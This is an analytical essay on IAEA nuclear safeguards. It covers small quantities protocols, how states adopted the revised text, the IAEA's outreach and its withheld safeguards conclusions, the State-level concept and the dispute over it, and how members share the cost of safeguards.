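A government has work to do before it can send even a short letter. The foreign ministry has to consult the country's radiation regulator, and in some countries parliament also has a say. The IAEA prepares the drafts. In April 2017 it also held seminars in Sudan and Ethiopia for officials and people from parliament, according to the IAEA's *Plan of Action to Promote the Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements*.

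### What a small administration has to do

The government first has to put someone in charge of nuclear material and tell the IAEA who it is. In a country without a reactor, this may be a radiation safety officer in the health ministry who does it alongside other work. Many governments did not do even this. In 2019, a quarter of the states with an SQP had no contact who responded to the IAEA on safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). That is about 23 of the 94 such states at the time.

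The official then needs the legal power to make hospitals, universities and companies answer questions. The IAEA found that nuclear laws in about a quarter of all states with safeguards did not sufficiently cover the subject.

Next, the official searches for uranium, plutonium and thorium. The official can leave out the cobalt-60 in a cancer clinic, which is dangerous but is not nuclear material. The shielding around it might count, because some older radiotherapy machines use depleted uranium to block radiation, as do some radiography cameras used to inspect welds. University chemistry departments may have old jars of uranium or thorium salts.

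Suppose the official finds four weld cameras with 15 kg of depleted uranium each, a jar with half a kilogram of natural uranium, and a neutron source with five grams of plutonium. The depleted uranium totals 60 kg, or 0.3% of the 20 tonnes that an SQP allows. The jar and the neutron source are also far below their limits. The official probably spent much more time finding these six items than listing them.

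The list becomes the initial report. In 2019, five initial reports were due from states with a revised protocol, and the IAEA received four. Two more states sent reports that had been due in earlier years.

After that, the state has to report its imports and exports once a year, which is usually little work. At the end of 2019, 62 states had a revised protocol, but the IAEA's tables show entries for inventory changes from only nine of them that year. Qatar had 101, Singapore 67, Kuwait 62 and Bahrain 52, while the other five states had five or fewer each. For the remaining 53, the tables don't show whether a state had nothing to report or forgot to report.

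Finally, the state has to let inspectors in when the IAEA asks. That means issuing visas, arranging access and sending someone to accompany them. The IAEA inspected four of the 62 states in 2019:

| State | Inspections | Person-days of inspection | Calendar days in the field, with travel and rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Lebanon | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Montenegro | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Uganda | 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
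| The other 58 states with a revised protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan, for comparison | 279 | 1,318 | 2,735 |

At that rate, a state with a revised protocol would see an inspector about once every 15 years. The average rate is probably somewhat higher, because the IAEA reported less fieldwork in some SQP states in 2019 than in 2018. Even if inspections were several times as frequent, they would take up very little of a government's time.

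Most of the work therefore comes in the first year or two, when the government has to find an official, pass any necessary law and survey the country. After that, a state with little nuclear trade has almost nothing to do. This may help explain why small administrations put off accepting the revision.

Small states that have an Additional Protocol seem to find it harder to keep up with, because it requires wider declarations every year. In 2019, 23 states with an Additional Protocol sent no declarations, and 21 of them had an SQP.

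### How many states accepted, and when

The table combines the IAEA's published counts with figures calculated from them. The IAEA reported that the number of original protocols fell by about 40% in the ten years to 2019, which implies about 53 in 2009. The 2023 figures come from counting back from later totals, using the IAEA's reports of which states changed and when.

| Date | States with an original protocol | States with a revised protocol |
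|---|---|---|
| 2005, at the time of the Board's decision | 76 | 0 |
| 2009 | about 53 | – |
| End of 2018 | 35 | 58 |
| End of 2019 | 32 | 62 |
| 2020, when the Director General wrote to them | 31 | 63 |
| Mid-2023 | 22 | 78 |
| End of 2023 | 21 | – |
| 30 June 2024 | 18 | 81 |
| End of 2024 | 15 | 84 |
| 30 June 2025 | 13 | 86 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | – |

The total of the two columns changes over time because states that rescind their protocols leave the table and states that conclude their first safeguards agreement join it. Sao Tome and Principe joined in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and Timor-Leste followed in 2024. Both started with the revised text.

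The number of original protocols fell by about six a year in the first four years, then by about two a year until 2019. The states that were ready to change seem to have done so early, leaving those with an objection, a weak administration or other priorities.

The IAEA named the 32 states that had an original protocol at the end of 2019. Nine of them gave it up between July 2023 and June 2025. Nauru, Fiji, Sierra Leone, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended theirs, while Bolivia and Saudi Arabia rescinded theirs. (Cyprus also amended a protocol in this period, but it was no longer operative, so the count did not change.) Because the Board has approved no protocols on the old text since 2005, the 11 states left at the end of 2025 must all be among the other 23:

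- in the Caribbean and South America, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Haiti, Saint Lucia, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago;
- in Asia and the Middle East, Bhutan, Brunei, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Yemen;
- in the Pacific, Kiribati, Samoa, the Solomon Islands and Tuvalu; and
- in Africa, Namibia and Sudan.

Twelve of these 23 had also changed their SQPs by the end of 2025. Yemen still had the original text in May 2025, according to UNIDIR. A table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, shows that only one of the 15 states with an original protocol at the end of 2024 also had an Additional Protocol. Haiti, Kyrgyzstan and Namibia all had Additional Protocols by 2012, so at least two of the three must have changed their SQPs.

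These counts leave out protocols for overseas territories. The Netherlands still had an original protocol for its Caribbean territories on 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). France amended its equivalent in 2019, and the United States had also done so by then.

Some original protocols were still in force in mid-2026. On 9 June, Australia urged the remaining states to amend or rescind theirs (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026). It also welcomed the entry into force that year of the first safeguards agreements for Somalia and Guinea, both with SQPs on the revised text. Somalia and Guinea concluded their agreements decades late, but they now have stricter duties than states that concluded theirs early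 and never updated their protocols.

### Why governments delayed

Few governments have explained why they were slow to accept the revision. Saudi Arabia is the one clear case of a stated objection. In 2005 it refused to give more access unless other states did the same. For the others, the best evidence is the IAEA's list of obstacles, compiled from two decades of outreach. It includes reluctance to accept "intrusive" verification and the hope of getting economic or security benefits in return. But the list covers Additional Protocols and first safeguards agreements as well as SQPs, and it does not link obstacles to particular countries.

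The IAEA separates the obstacles by type of state. For states with substantial nuclear activities, it mentions the expectation of "something 'in return'". For IAEA members with little nuclear material, it lists technical officials' lack of access to ministries, limited knowledge of safeguards and the legal requirements, and the low priority of non-proliferation. For countries outside the IAEA, it lists limited awareness and reluctance to deal with very technical matters.

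This evidence suggests that objection in principle was not the main cause of delay among small states. However, the IAEA depends on these governments' goodwill and has reason to describe them as busy rather than unwilling, which weakens the evidence. It is also hard to distinguish a government that objects silently from one that has overlooked the IAEA's letter.

There is stronger evidence that a lack of staff and laws slowed acceptance. Administrations that could not meet a duty they had already accepted were unlikely to take on another quickly. Besides the states with no responsive contact, the IAEA found some that had never set up the national accounting system their agreements require. In 2019 it identified 19 states that had yet to submit a required first inventory or their first declarations under an Additional Protocol. Fiji and Haiti had each had an Additional Protocol in force since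 2006, but neither sent a declaration in 2019.

But weak administration does not explain every case. In 2019, Mongolia sent 18 declarations under its Additional Protocol. Namibia sent 13 and admitted inspectors twice under that protocol, and Kyrgyzstan sent 21 and admitted them three times. All three states still had an original SQP, though they evidently had staff who could prepare declarations and had accepted wider access than the revised SQP would give. Judging by what these governments did, most likely nobody had made the amendment a priority, perhaps because the Additional Protocol already seemed to cover the subject.

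The Netherlands is an even clearer case, because it almost certainly has the expertise to amend an SQP for a few islands. Its nuclear authorities handled 53 inspections in the European part of the country in 2019, and the government has helped pay for the IAEA's efforts to persuade other states to amend theirs. Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten govern themselves in most matters, so the delay may come from needing several governments to agree, though this too is an inference. New Zealand had a similar problem with the Cook Islands and Niue. Its safeguards agreement covers them, but its amended protocol still did not apply to them in 2019.

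Money may also matter to states that are not IAEA members, because they must reimburse the agency for its safeguards spending. Under the revised protocol, they could be billed for an inspector's trip. The IAEA does not list this among the obstacles to acceptance, and the sums would be small because inspections are so rare. Still, a finance ministry might question paying anything when the state has no nuclear activity to protect.

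The NPT's own meetings also put little pressure on governments. The 2026 Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post, traces four safeguards topics through the drafts (the IAEA's role, compliance and Iran, the Additional Protocol, and attacks on nuclear facilities), but SQPs are not among them. Even an agreed document could only have repeated the request.

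### Seminars, letters and training

The IAEA held about 40 seminars and briefings between early 2006 and April 2023 to promote safeguards agreements, Additional Protocols and the revised SQP. The first, in Vienna in February 2006, had participants from 33 SQP states. Later events were often for a single country, so that officials from several ministries could hear the same explanation together. This format suited a problem the IAEA had noticed in many countries, where technical officials understood the request but could not get a minister to look at it.

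Several countries took years to act after such an event:

| State | IAEA event for its officials | When it amended its protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | April 2017 | 2019 |
| Mongolia | June 2015 | Second half of 2024 |
| Oman | June 2019 | Second half of 2024 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | April 2021 | First half of 2025 |

Myanmar had seminars in August 2013 and December 2014 but still had the original protocol text at the end of 2019. Laos had one in 2013, and the IAEA held two more for it in 2021 and 2022. The seminars may have helped all of these states, but with gaps of two to nine years, it is hard to credit any one of them.

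In 2020 Grossi wrote to the 31 states that still had an original protocol and asked them to amend or rescind it as soon as possible. He told the Board that "the old standard SQP is simply not adequate" (IAEA, 2020). In his letter, he explained that the IAEA received no declarations of nuclear material from these states and could not verify anything on the ground, so it was finding it increasingly hard to reach a credible conclusion about them. He offered the IAEA's help with the change.

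Some of that help goes through COMPASS, a programme that Grossi launched in 2020 to strengthen national safeguards authorities and accounting systems. It seems to have grown out of a project for the 19 states that owed the IAEA their first reports. By April 2020, one of them had sent its first declarations under an Additional Protocol and another its first inventory. The IAEA planned to continue the work that year with interested states that had at least one nuclear facility, which would have left out the smallest states.

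COMPASS has had a mix of participants. According to the IAEA, the cycle that began in 2024 included Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. Bangladesh and Ghana have nuclear facilities, Cameroon had amended its SQP in 2019, and Bolivia rescinded its SQP in the first half of 2024. Xinhua reported that the programme had completed its first regular cycle by November 2026.

COMPASS therefore helps states carry out duties that they have already accepted, or are about to accept, and does little directly to persuade the rest. The IAEA has deliberately separated persuasion from training because, in its experience, explaining detailed reporting rules to ministers, or policy to technicians, can be counterproductive. It prefers to persuade policymakers first and to concentrate training on states that have already decided to accept the duties. For example, its visit to Sierra Leone in 2024 or 2025 came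 after the country had amended its SQP.

A government worried about its capacity has to commit itself before it gets most of the training. Outreach relies heavily on donations from countries such as Australia, Japan and Sweden, and the IAEA invites non-member states to its seminars only when donations cover the cost.

### The decision to stop drawing conclusions

Until recently, having an original protocol made no difference to the conclusion the IAEA published about a state. For 2019, it concluded that declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in all 32 states with an original protocol. It reached the same conclusion for Argentina, where it had carried out 53 inspections that year. Tuvalu had received no inspections and did not have to send an inventory. The conclusion for Tuvalu was probably true, but it meant little because the IAEA had no declaration to check anything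 against.

The IAEA described the problem in stronger terms over several years. In 2020 Grossi called it "increasingly challenging" to draw a credible conclusion for these states. In its plan covering the year to June 2024, the IAEA said its ability to draw such conclusions was "significantly affected", but it still drew them for 2023. It first withheld them in its statement for 2024, published in mid-2025. According to JAEA's comparison of the two statements, the number of states without a conclusion for this reason rose from zero for 2023 to 15 for 2024.

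In August 2025 the IAEA gave as its reasons the lack of initial reports and inspections and the long time that had passed since the Board's 2005 decision. Only the last reason was new, which suggests that the IAEA had waited to let states amend their protocols and then decided that they had had enough time.

Whether the IAEA draws a conclusion for a state depends on which protocol text is in force, and apparently not on how much the IAEA learned about the state during the year. For 2024, it withheld conclusions only from the 15 states that still had the original text. Saudi Arabia had that text until it rescinded its protocol on 31 December 2024, and it still received a conclusion for the year. A state that amends its protocol can therefore get its conclusion back at once, before inspectors have visited.

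How much a state loses without a conclusion depends on its plans. If it wants to buy a reactor, the missing conclusion gives suppliers a reason to hesitate. An island state with a few weld cameras loses a line in an annual report that few people in the country read, though it may be embarrassed when other governments raise the matter, as Australia did at the Board in June 2026. The states without a conclusion are mostly those with the least to lose, so withholding one puts little pressure on them.

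### Whether the pressure worked

The simplest test is to count how many states gave up the original protocol in each period. Because the number of states that still had it kept shrinking, the share that gave it up matters as well as the count.

| Period | States that gave up the original protocol | Average per year | Share of the remaining group that left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019 | about 12 | about 2 | about 5% |
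| 2020 to 2023 | 11 | just under 3 | about 10% |
| 2024 | 6 | 6 | 29% |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 27% |

Amendments came faster after the 2020 letters. The yearly share roughly doubled, even though the easier cases had presumably gone first. The letters probably helped, since they brought a request from the head of the IAEA to foreign ministers who might never have seen the earlier ones. But some of the increase could have happened without them, because the IAEA was also holding seminars and online meetings in these years, and three states had already amended their protocols in 2019.

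The much larger rise came in 2024, when six states left. Saudi Arabia's departure had little to do with the IAEA's campaign, since it was about to fuel a research reactor. Bolivia may well have had a similar reason, because it also rescinded its protocol instead of amending it, as a state must if it has or plans a facility. Excluding these two, four of 21 states left, or 19%, still almost twice the earlier rate.

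Departures did not increase after mid-2025, when the IAEA published the first statement without the withheld conclusions, although they should have if withholding the conclusions had caused the rise. Three states left in each half of 2024 and two in each half of 2025. These were 14%, 17%, 13% and 15% of the states remaining at the start of each half-year, a roughly steady rate given such small numbers.

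The IAEA may have warned governments privately before it published the statement, so some of the 2024 amendments could have been a response to that warning. This is less likely for Fiji and Sierra Leone, which amended in the first half of 2024, when the IAEA still described its ability to draw conclusions as affected. Governments have often taken years to act, so a 2024 amendment could just as easily be a late response to the 2020 letter. For the same reason, any effect of the withheld conclusions on the remaining states might not appear until 2027 or later.

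## 1990s to 2026: from counting material to assessing the whole state

While the IAEA was trying to learn more about states with almost no nuclear material, states with large nuclear industries were complaining in the 1990s that it still inspected them too much, despite the ceilings on inspection they had won in 1971. They also felt that a good record brought them no benefit. In response, the IAEA first relaxed routine inspection in states where it had found no sign of hidden activity, and later began to plan its work from an analysis of each state's capabilities as a whole.

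### Rules that took no account of a state's record

INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspection but lets the IAEA decide how much to do within those limits. In 1987 Jon Jennekens, the new head of the safeguards department, set up a project to write common rules so that practice would be more consistent around the world. Larrimore, who was the project's technical secretary, recalls that the work took three years. The resulting Safeguards Criteria applied from 1991 and specified how often inspectors should visit each type of plant and how much they should check, depending on the amount and type of nuclear material.

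The frequency of inspection depended partly on how soon the IAEA wanted to detect the loss of a significant quantity:

- within one month for material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, such as separated plutonium;
- within three months for such material in irradiated fuel; and
- within a year for material that would first need enrichment or irradiation, such as natural uranium.

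How much inspectors checked depended on whether they were aiming for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of detection. The highest figures applied to the most dangerous material.

Under the criteria, the IAEA assumed that any state might have everything it needed to turn diverted material into a weapon. This treated all governments alike, but it meant that a country with many reactors could do little to reduce its inspections except have less material. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) acknowledged that the agency's staff had given "little consideration" to the state as a whole when deciding how much to inspect.

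Inspectors spent 2,735 days in Japan in 2019, equal to about a fifth of their worldwide total for 2023. The share is approximate because the years differ. By 2019 Japan was already under the lighter arrangements that the IAEA had introduced in response to such complaints.

States like Japan had most of the material, so even a fair rule based on material would send most inspectors to them. Their complaint became more persuasive after routine inspection missed Iraq's secret programme. But before the Additional Protocol, a good record mostly meant that inspectors had found nothing wrong in the places they were allowed to visit. The IAEA needed better evidence about the rest of the country before it could safely reward a state for its record.

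### Integrated safeguards: fewer routine visits after wider access

The Additional Protocol made that evidence easier to get, but it could also have added a second layer of inspection to the first. Mayhew reports that as soon as the Board approved the model text in May 1997, several members raised this problem and asked for the two sets of measures to be combined. The IAEA called the combination "integrated safeguards". It put the first plan for a state into practice in 2001, and the Board accepted the general framework in 2002 with little discussion. Mayhew thinks the emphasis on saving money probably helped.

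Even after a state signed an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could relax its routine checks there only once it had reached the broader conclusion, which it has to renew every year.

The clearest reduction was for spent fuel at reactors. The IAEA extended its detection goal for this fuel from three months to a year, according to Larrimore. Spent fuel contains plutonium, but a state can't use it without a reprocessing plant. The IAEA assumed that it would probably notice preparations for a secret plant, so it could check the fuel less often. If each period requires one visit, a country with ten reactors would go from 40 such visits a year to 10. But this was a change in a goal, and the number of visits a country actually received also depended on its other nuclear material and facilities.

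The IAEA made up for some of the lost visits with unannounced inspections and remote monitoring. An operator who knows that inspectors come every third month also knows when they will be away, so a few unannounced visits can deter more than many scheduled ones. By the end of 2013, the IAEA had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states, and 278 camera and radiation systems were sending it data remotely, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Operators saw inspectors less often but had to be ready for them at any time, although Japan and West Germany had wanted longer notice in 1970.

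By 2014 integrated safeguards covered 53 states, including Japan, Germany and Canada. The IAEA compared their share of the material with their share of the safeguards budget:

| Group of states in 2014 | Number of states | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget | Budget share divided by material share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | about 50% | about 0.7 |
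| With an Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion yet | 54 | about 2% | about 8% | about 4 |
| With a comprehensive safeguards agreement only | 55 | 2% | more than 20% | more than 10 |

These figures, which the IAEA presented as evidence of greater efficiency, show much less than a before-and-after comparison would. Inspection effort per kilogram falls as programmes grow even under the 1971 formulas, so the first group would have looked cheap anyway. The third group included Iran, where the IAEA had to monitor an enrichment programme and had serious questions about past work. A government in the first group may also care more about the total than the ratio. Half of the budget still went to 53 of the 180 states with safeguards agreements.

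The 53 also included the Holy See, Palau and Mali, so the arrangement was not just for industrial powers. Libya had run a secret nuclear programme that came to light in 2003 and 2004, but it was on the list too, so a state could evidently recover from a bad record.

### Planning from the whole state down

Under integrated safeguards, inspections still relied mainly on the criteria for each type of plant, with adjustments. The State-level approach goes further, and *ESARDA Contributions to IAEA's State Level Concept* describes the change as a move from "bottom-up" plans, built from individual facilities, to "top-down" plans that start from the state. The IAEA introduced the term "State-level concept" for the general idea in its report on safeguards in 2004, and it revised the method between 2019 and 2024.

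Two hypothetical states illustrate the revised method as the IAEA described it in August 2025. Both have an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion. The first has a 5-megawatt (thermal) research reactor whose core contains 20 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20%. The second has a plant that enriches uranium to 4% for power reactors and stores many tonnes of the product.

IAEA staff begin by listing every technically plausible path by which the state could acquire material for a weapon, without judging whether it wants to. The reactor state could remove spent fuel and extract plutonium in a hidden laboratory. It could also put undeclared uranium in the reactor and extract the plutonium this produces, or build a secret enrichment plant. The enrichment state could make highly enriched uranium in its declared plant, or move some of its 4% uranium to a secret plant and enrich it further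 there.

To keep its time estimates consistent, the IAEA defined a model secret facility with help from experts from 13 countries and the European Commission. The model sets standard times for processing a significant quantity and lists the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run the facility. The IAEA then classes each path as taking up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more.

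The reactor state's plutonium paths are probably long. As a rule of thumb, a reactor can make about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. A five-megawatt reactor running 200 days a year would make at most about 1 kg a year, so a significant quantity of 8 kg would take at least eight years. Using the fresh fuel would not help much, because the core contains only about 4 kg of uranium-235, a sixth of what the state would need as highly enriched uranium. The path through a secret enrichment plant is harder to classify. A country with little industry might need well over five years, while one with advanced engineering firms might need less.

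The enrichment state is much closer to a weapon. One tonne of its product contains more than enough uranium-235 for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, and the state already has a plant that can enrich the product further. When the necessary plants already exist, the IAEA's conversion time of 3 to 12 months puts this path in the shortest class.

**Setting detection goals.** The IAEA sets higher goals for short paths and for paths that involve sensitive material or processes. It then sets a target for detecting each step on a path, so that the targets together meet the goal for the whole path. Its 2025 account gives no figures or formula, but the percentages from the old criteria can illustrate the principle. Suppose the goal is 90% for the enrichment state's shortest path and 20% for a long path in the reactor state, and that detecting one step doesn't affect the chance of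 detecting another.

The long path has three steps: irradiating the uranium, extracting the plutonium and making metal from it. A 7% chance of detecting each step would be enough, since that gives about a 20% chance of detecting at least one (1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.2). The short path has only two steps, misusing the enrichment plant and making metal, and each would need a detection chance of about 68%. But a small metal workshop is easy to hide, and if the IAEA had only a 20% chance of finding it, the chance of detecting misuse of the plant would have to rise to 87.5%. Most of the effort would therefore go to the enrichment plant.

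**Choosing the measures.** A team of IAEA staff assigned to the state then decides what to do, how often and how thoroughly. At the enrichment plant, this could mean frequent unannounced inspections, cameras, seals and samples that would contain traces of highly enriched uranium if the plant had made any. In the reactor state, inspectors could cover several targets in one visit by counting the fuel, checking the reactor's design and taking samples from its hot cell (a shielded room for handling radioactive material). Occasionally visiting a university laboratory and regularly reading the country's scientific papers would help them detect the hidden steps. Senior managers and a departmental committee review the plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

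Under the old criteria, the IAEA would have assumed that both states could process whatever they diverted. The new method lets it take into account that one of them can't yet. In principle, the same reasoning could let the IAEA keep its rights in a country without a reactor while carrying out almost no inspections there. For a state with a small quantities protocol, the IAEA's plan has to leave out the measures that the protocol suspends.

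### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

For years the State-level concept attracted little attention outside the IAEA, which had written individual plans only for states with the broader conclusion. But the IAEA intended to extend these plans to every state with a safeguards agreement, and in 2012 this led to what *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, calls "heated disagreement". Some governments disliked the idea, and some disliked how the IAEA's staff had communicated it. That September the General Conference asked for a report.

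The report, GOV/2013/38, came out in August 2013 and made matters worse. The Board discussed it at three meetings that September, filling about 260 paragraphs of the official record. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, described the response as "decidedly vitriolic" and complained that some states were using it to question measures that had been in place since the early 1990s. At the General Conference the same month, many states objected to mentioning the concept in the annual safeguards resolution. *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, which shared their concerns, welcomed the objections.

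Russia and other critics feared that IAEA staff would treat states subjectively or on political grounds. Russia can hardly have been worried mainly about its own burden, since nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only at plants they have offered. The change mattered more to states with comprehensive agreements. Under the criteria, their governments could work out roughly how much inspection to expect from the material they had, but under the new concept the amount would also depend on IAEA officials' judgments about the country.

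The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of states that coordinate their positions on the NPT, called the concept an "important advancement" in a working paper for the treaty's 2015 conference and urged all member states to back it.

After six technical meetings with member states, the IAEA issued a second and much longer report, GOV/2014/41, in August 2014. Its main reply to the charge of subjectivity was a closed list of six "State-specific factors" that could influence a plan:

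- the type of safeguards agreement and of safeguards conclusion;
- the state's fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
- the technical quality of its national accounting system;
- whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring;
- how the state cooperates with the IAEA; and
- the IAEA's experience of safeguards in the state.

The IAEA had already promised in 2013 that it would assess these factors objectively, would not use them to grade states and would leave out political considerations. The first four factors are easy to defend because anyone can look up whether a state has an Additional Protocol or an enrichment plant, and the 1971 rules already took account of a country's fuel cycle and its nuclear material accounts.

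The last two leave more room for judgement. An outsider could check some of the IAEA's examples of cooperation, such as whether declarations arrive on time and are correct. Another example was how far a state helps to resolve anomalies, and an inspector who wants a quick answer could see a government that insists on its legal rights as uncooperative. The critics were right to worry about this, but the alternative was for the IAEA to ignore how a state behaves, which was the original complaint of the states with large programmes.

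Another worry was the use of information from third parties, which can include other countries' intelligence services. The IAEA replied that it would validate such information, and that the overwhelming majority of what it used came from the states themselves and from its own work. The second point is not very reassuring, since a single intelligence report can put a country under suspicion. The 2014 report gave more harmless examples, such as a satellite image showing a building that was missing from the state's site map, and a scientific paper about experiments with nuclear material that the state had not listed. In both cases the IAEA would first ask the state for an explanation.

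The IAEA gave firm assurances that the concept would create no new legal rights or duties, would not be used to get Additional Protocol access in a state without one, and would not move inspection effort from one group of states to another. It also said that checking nuclear material accounts in the field would remain the core of the work. For states without the broader conclusion, the old criteria would remain the main basis for inspections at declared plants.

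Larrimore raised a more technical problem at the time. The IAEA had long had figures for how much declared material could go missing and how quickly it wanted to detect the loss. It had no such figures for undeclared activities, so it was unclear how often inspectors should look for them or how to justify the frequency chosen. The path lengths in the later method fill part of this gap.

The Board took note of the second report in September 2014, and the dispute eased. Critics had begun to use the IAEA's assurances for their own purposes. That month Brazil, which had an enrichment plant and no Additional Protocol, proposed adding a paragraph based on the report to the safeguards resolution, according to the IAEA (2014). In its resolution ten years later, the General Conference still listed the main assurances and stressed that only objective factors should count. It also asked for further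 reports to address "questions and issues raised by some Member States", so the dispute had not ended.

### Differentiating without discriminating

In its 2025 report, the IAEA claimed that its method allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination". Larrimore dates the idea of "differentiation without discrimination" to the planning of integrated safeguards around 2000, before the method existed.

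The claim is reasonable if it means that the IAEA applies one procedure to everyone and that different results come from different facts. By that standard, the revision completed in 2024 was an improvement. Previously, two teams might have given different estimates of how long similar countries would need to build a reprocessing plant. Now they start from the same model facility and the same goals. Experts from Russia and the United States helped define the model, which makes it harder to dismiss as one side's view of the other.

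But other governments can't easily check the result. The plans are internal documents, and the IAEA discusses the relevant parts only with the state concerned, so a government that suspects its neighbour of getting better terms can't compare the two plans. The IAEA describes the results of the new procedure as consistent and reproducible, and it explained the procedure informally to 25 Board members, but neither of these is an outside review.

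The choice of facts can also favour some states over others. The IAEA bases its goals on a state's technical capabilities, its agreement and its safeguards conclusion. Technical capability counts against advanced industrial countries, because a state with good chemical engineers and machine tools could build a secret plant faster than one without them. Germany and Japan could therefore have shorter paths than a poorer country with the same reactors. This partly revives their old complaint, since the IAEA deliberately leaves their intentions out of the analysis. The broader conclusion works in their favour, because the IAEA doesn't need to cover every path every year in a state that has received it.

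Another objection is that a state that declines the voluntary Additional Protocol breaks no rule, but can't get the broader safeguards conclusion or the largest reductions, which depend on that conclusion. The IAEA can answer that it knows less about such a state, so it has to check more of what it can see. That reason is technical, but the arrangement also gives the state an incentive to accept a duty that the NPT does not impose.

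By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states, all with the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, it reported "no change or a reduction" in the expected average number of field verification activities per year. A few needed a limited increase.

This is good news for states with large programmes, though less good than it may seem. The figure covers the activities in the IAEA's plans, and the actual inspections could differ. Because it counts activities, it would not show whether visits had become longer or more thorough. The IAEA had also wanted the new method to fit within its existing resources, so a large overall increase was always unlikely. The comparison also starts from plans that were already light. According to the NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the IAEA had finished an earlier update of its 53 original plans in 2016.

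The IAEA is still adapting the revised method for the harder cases, which are states that have an Additional Protocol but not the broader conclusion, and states that have only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspections are less likely to decrease in these states, because the IAEA has less evidence about hidden activity there and has to cover every plausible path each year. Some of their governments would also be among the quickest to see an increase in inspections as political.

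## Do states regard burdens that grow with activity as fair?

For more than fifty years, states have accepted safeguards that grow with their nuclear activity. It is harder to tell whether they think this is fair, because a government may sign a small quantities protocol (SQP) simply to save its officials work. Governments argue openly about who pays for safeguards and about the five nuclear-weapon states, but say much less about the scaling itself.

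### The case for proportional burdens

A proportional rule does not name countries. If a state with ten reactors and a state with five grams of plutonium swapped nuclear programmes, they would swap inspections too. They would not under a list that assigned one treatment to Japan and another to Tuvalu, even if that list led to the same inspections this year.

The rule also gives a government some control over its burden. It can keep less plutonium, build fewer plants or improve its accounts, whereas it can do little about its size or its neighbours. (A country with few other sources of electricity has less of a choice.)

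Focusing inspections on states with more nuclear activity also improves security, because an inspector is far more likely to catch the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium during a day at a reprocessing plant than during a day in a physics department. The IAEA's members have applied similar reasoning to diplomacy. According to the IAEA, the General Conference proposed a plan in 2000 for bringing more safeguards agreements into force, which included more work by the Director General, especially with states that have substantial nuclear activities.

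This last argument assumes that activity is a good guide to risk, which is only partly true. Iraq's declared activity revealed little about its secret programme. A rule can therefore scale most procedures, but every state has to keep at least the duties to make a declaration and to let someone check it, both of which the original SQP removed.

### How members share the cost

The IAEA's members pay for safeguards on a different principle. The Director General proposed a regular budget assessment of about €439 million for 2026, of which about €172 million was for safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). (Both figures count a dollar as a euro.)

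The IAEA derives each member's base rate from the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. The UN scale depends mainly on national income. The IAEA sets the top rate at 25%, keeps its 21 poorest members at 0.001% each, and multiplies the other UN rates by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%. A country with a UN rate of 0.5% has a base rate of about 0.48%, or about €829,000 a year for safeguards, regardless of how many reactors it has.

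For decades many poorer members paid less than their base rate towards safeguards, and richer members made up the difference. The IAEA calls this relief "shielding". The 1971 cap on developing countries' share was an early form of it. The phase-out began in 2006 and divided shielded members into four categories, with periods of 7, 12, 17 and 25 years.

| Group of members | Number | What they pay towards safeguards in 2026 |
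|---|---|---|
| At the base rate: 23 that joined after the phase-out began, and three from Category 1, where relief ended in 2012 | 26 | 100% of their base rate |
| Shielded, Category 2 | 122 in Categories 2 to 4 together | 100%, since relief ended in 2019 |
| Shielded, Category 3 | | 100%, since relief ended in 2024 |
| Shielded, Category 4 | | 88% |
| Unshielded | 32 | More than 100%, to cover the balance |

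Therefore, if most of the 122 "shielded" members belong to Category 2 or 3, most are not actually shielded. Category 4's relief period is eight years longer than Category 3's, so it should end in 2032 if both periods began at the same time.

For a Category 4 member paying the lowest rate, the full share of the safeguards budget would be €1,724. Shielding reduces this to €1,517, saving the member about €207 a year. It also pays about €2,670 towards the IAEA's other work. The remaining relief costs the richer members little as well. If Category 4 accounted for a tenth of all base rates, the 32 unshielded members would have to cover about €2 million between them.

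The dispute over shares began before the phase-out, as advanced non-nuclear-weapon states already thought the 1971 limits were unfair. In an April 2025 working paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, mostly developing countries, asked the IAEA to recognise and respect the "differentiated nature of the financial obligations" of its members. This looks like a defence of lower payments for poorer states, although the group did not mention shielding.

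Governments also disagree about the size of the budget. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) write that some governments insisted on cuts regardless of the work's actual cost, then paid voluntarily for programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major voluntary contributor, and China has become a significant one. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, the IAEA keeps to zero nominal growth, with no increase even for inflation, despite rising demand for its services.

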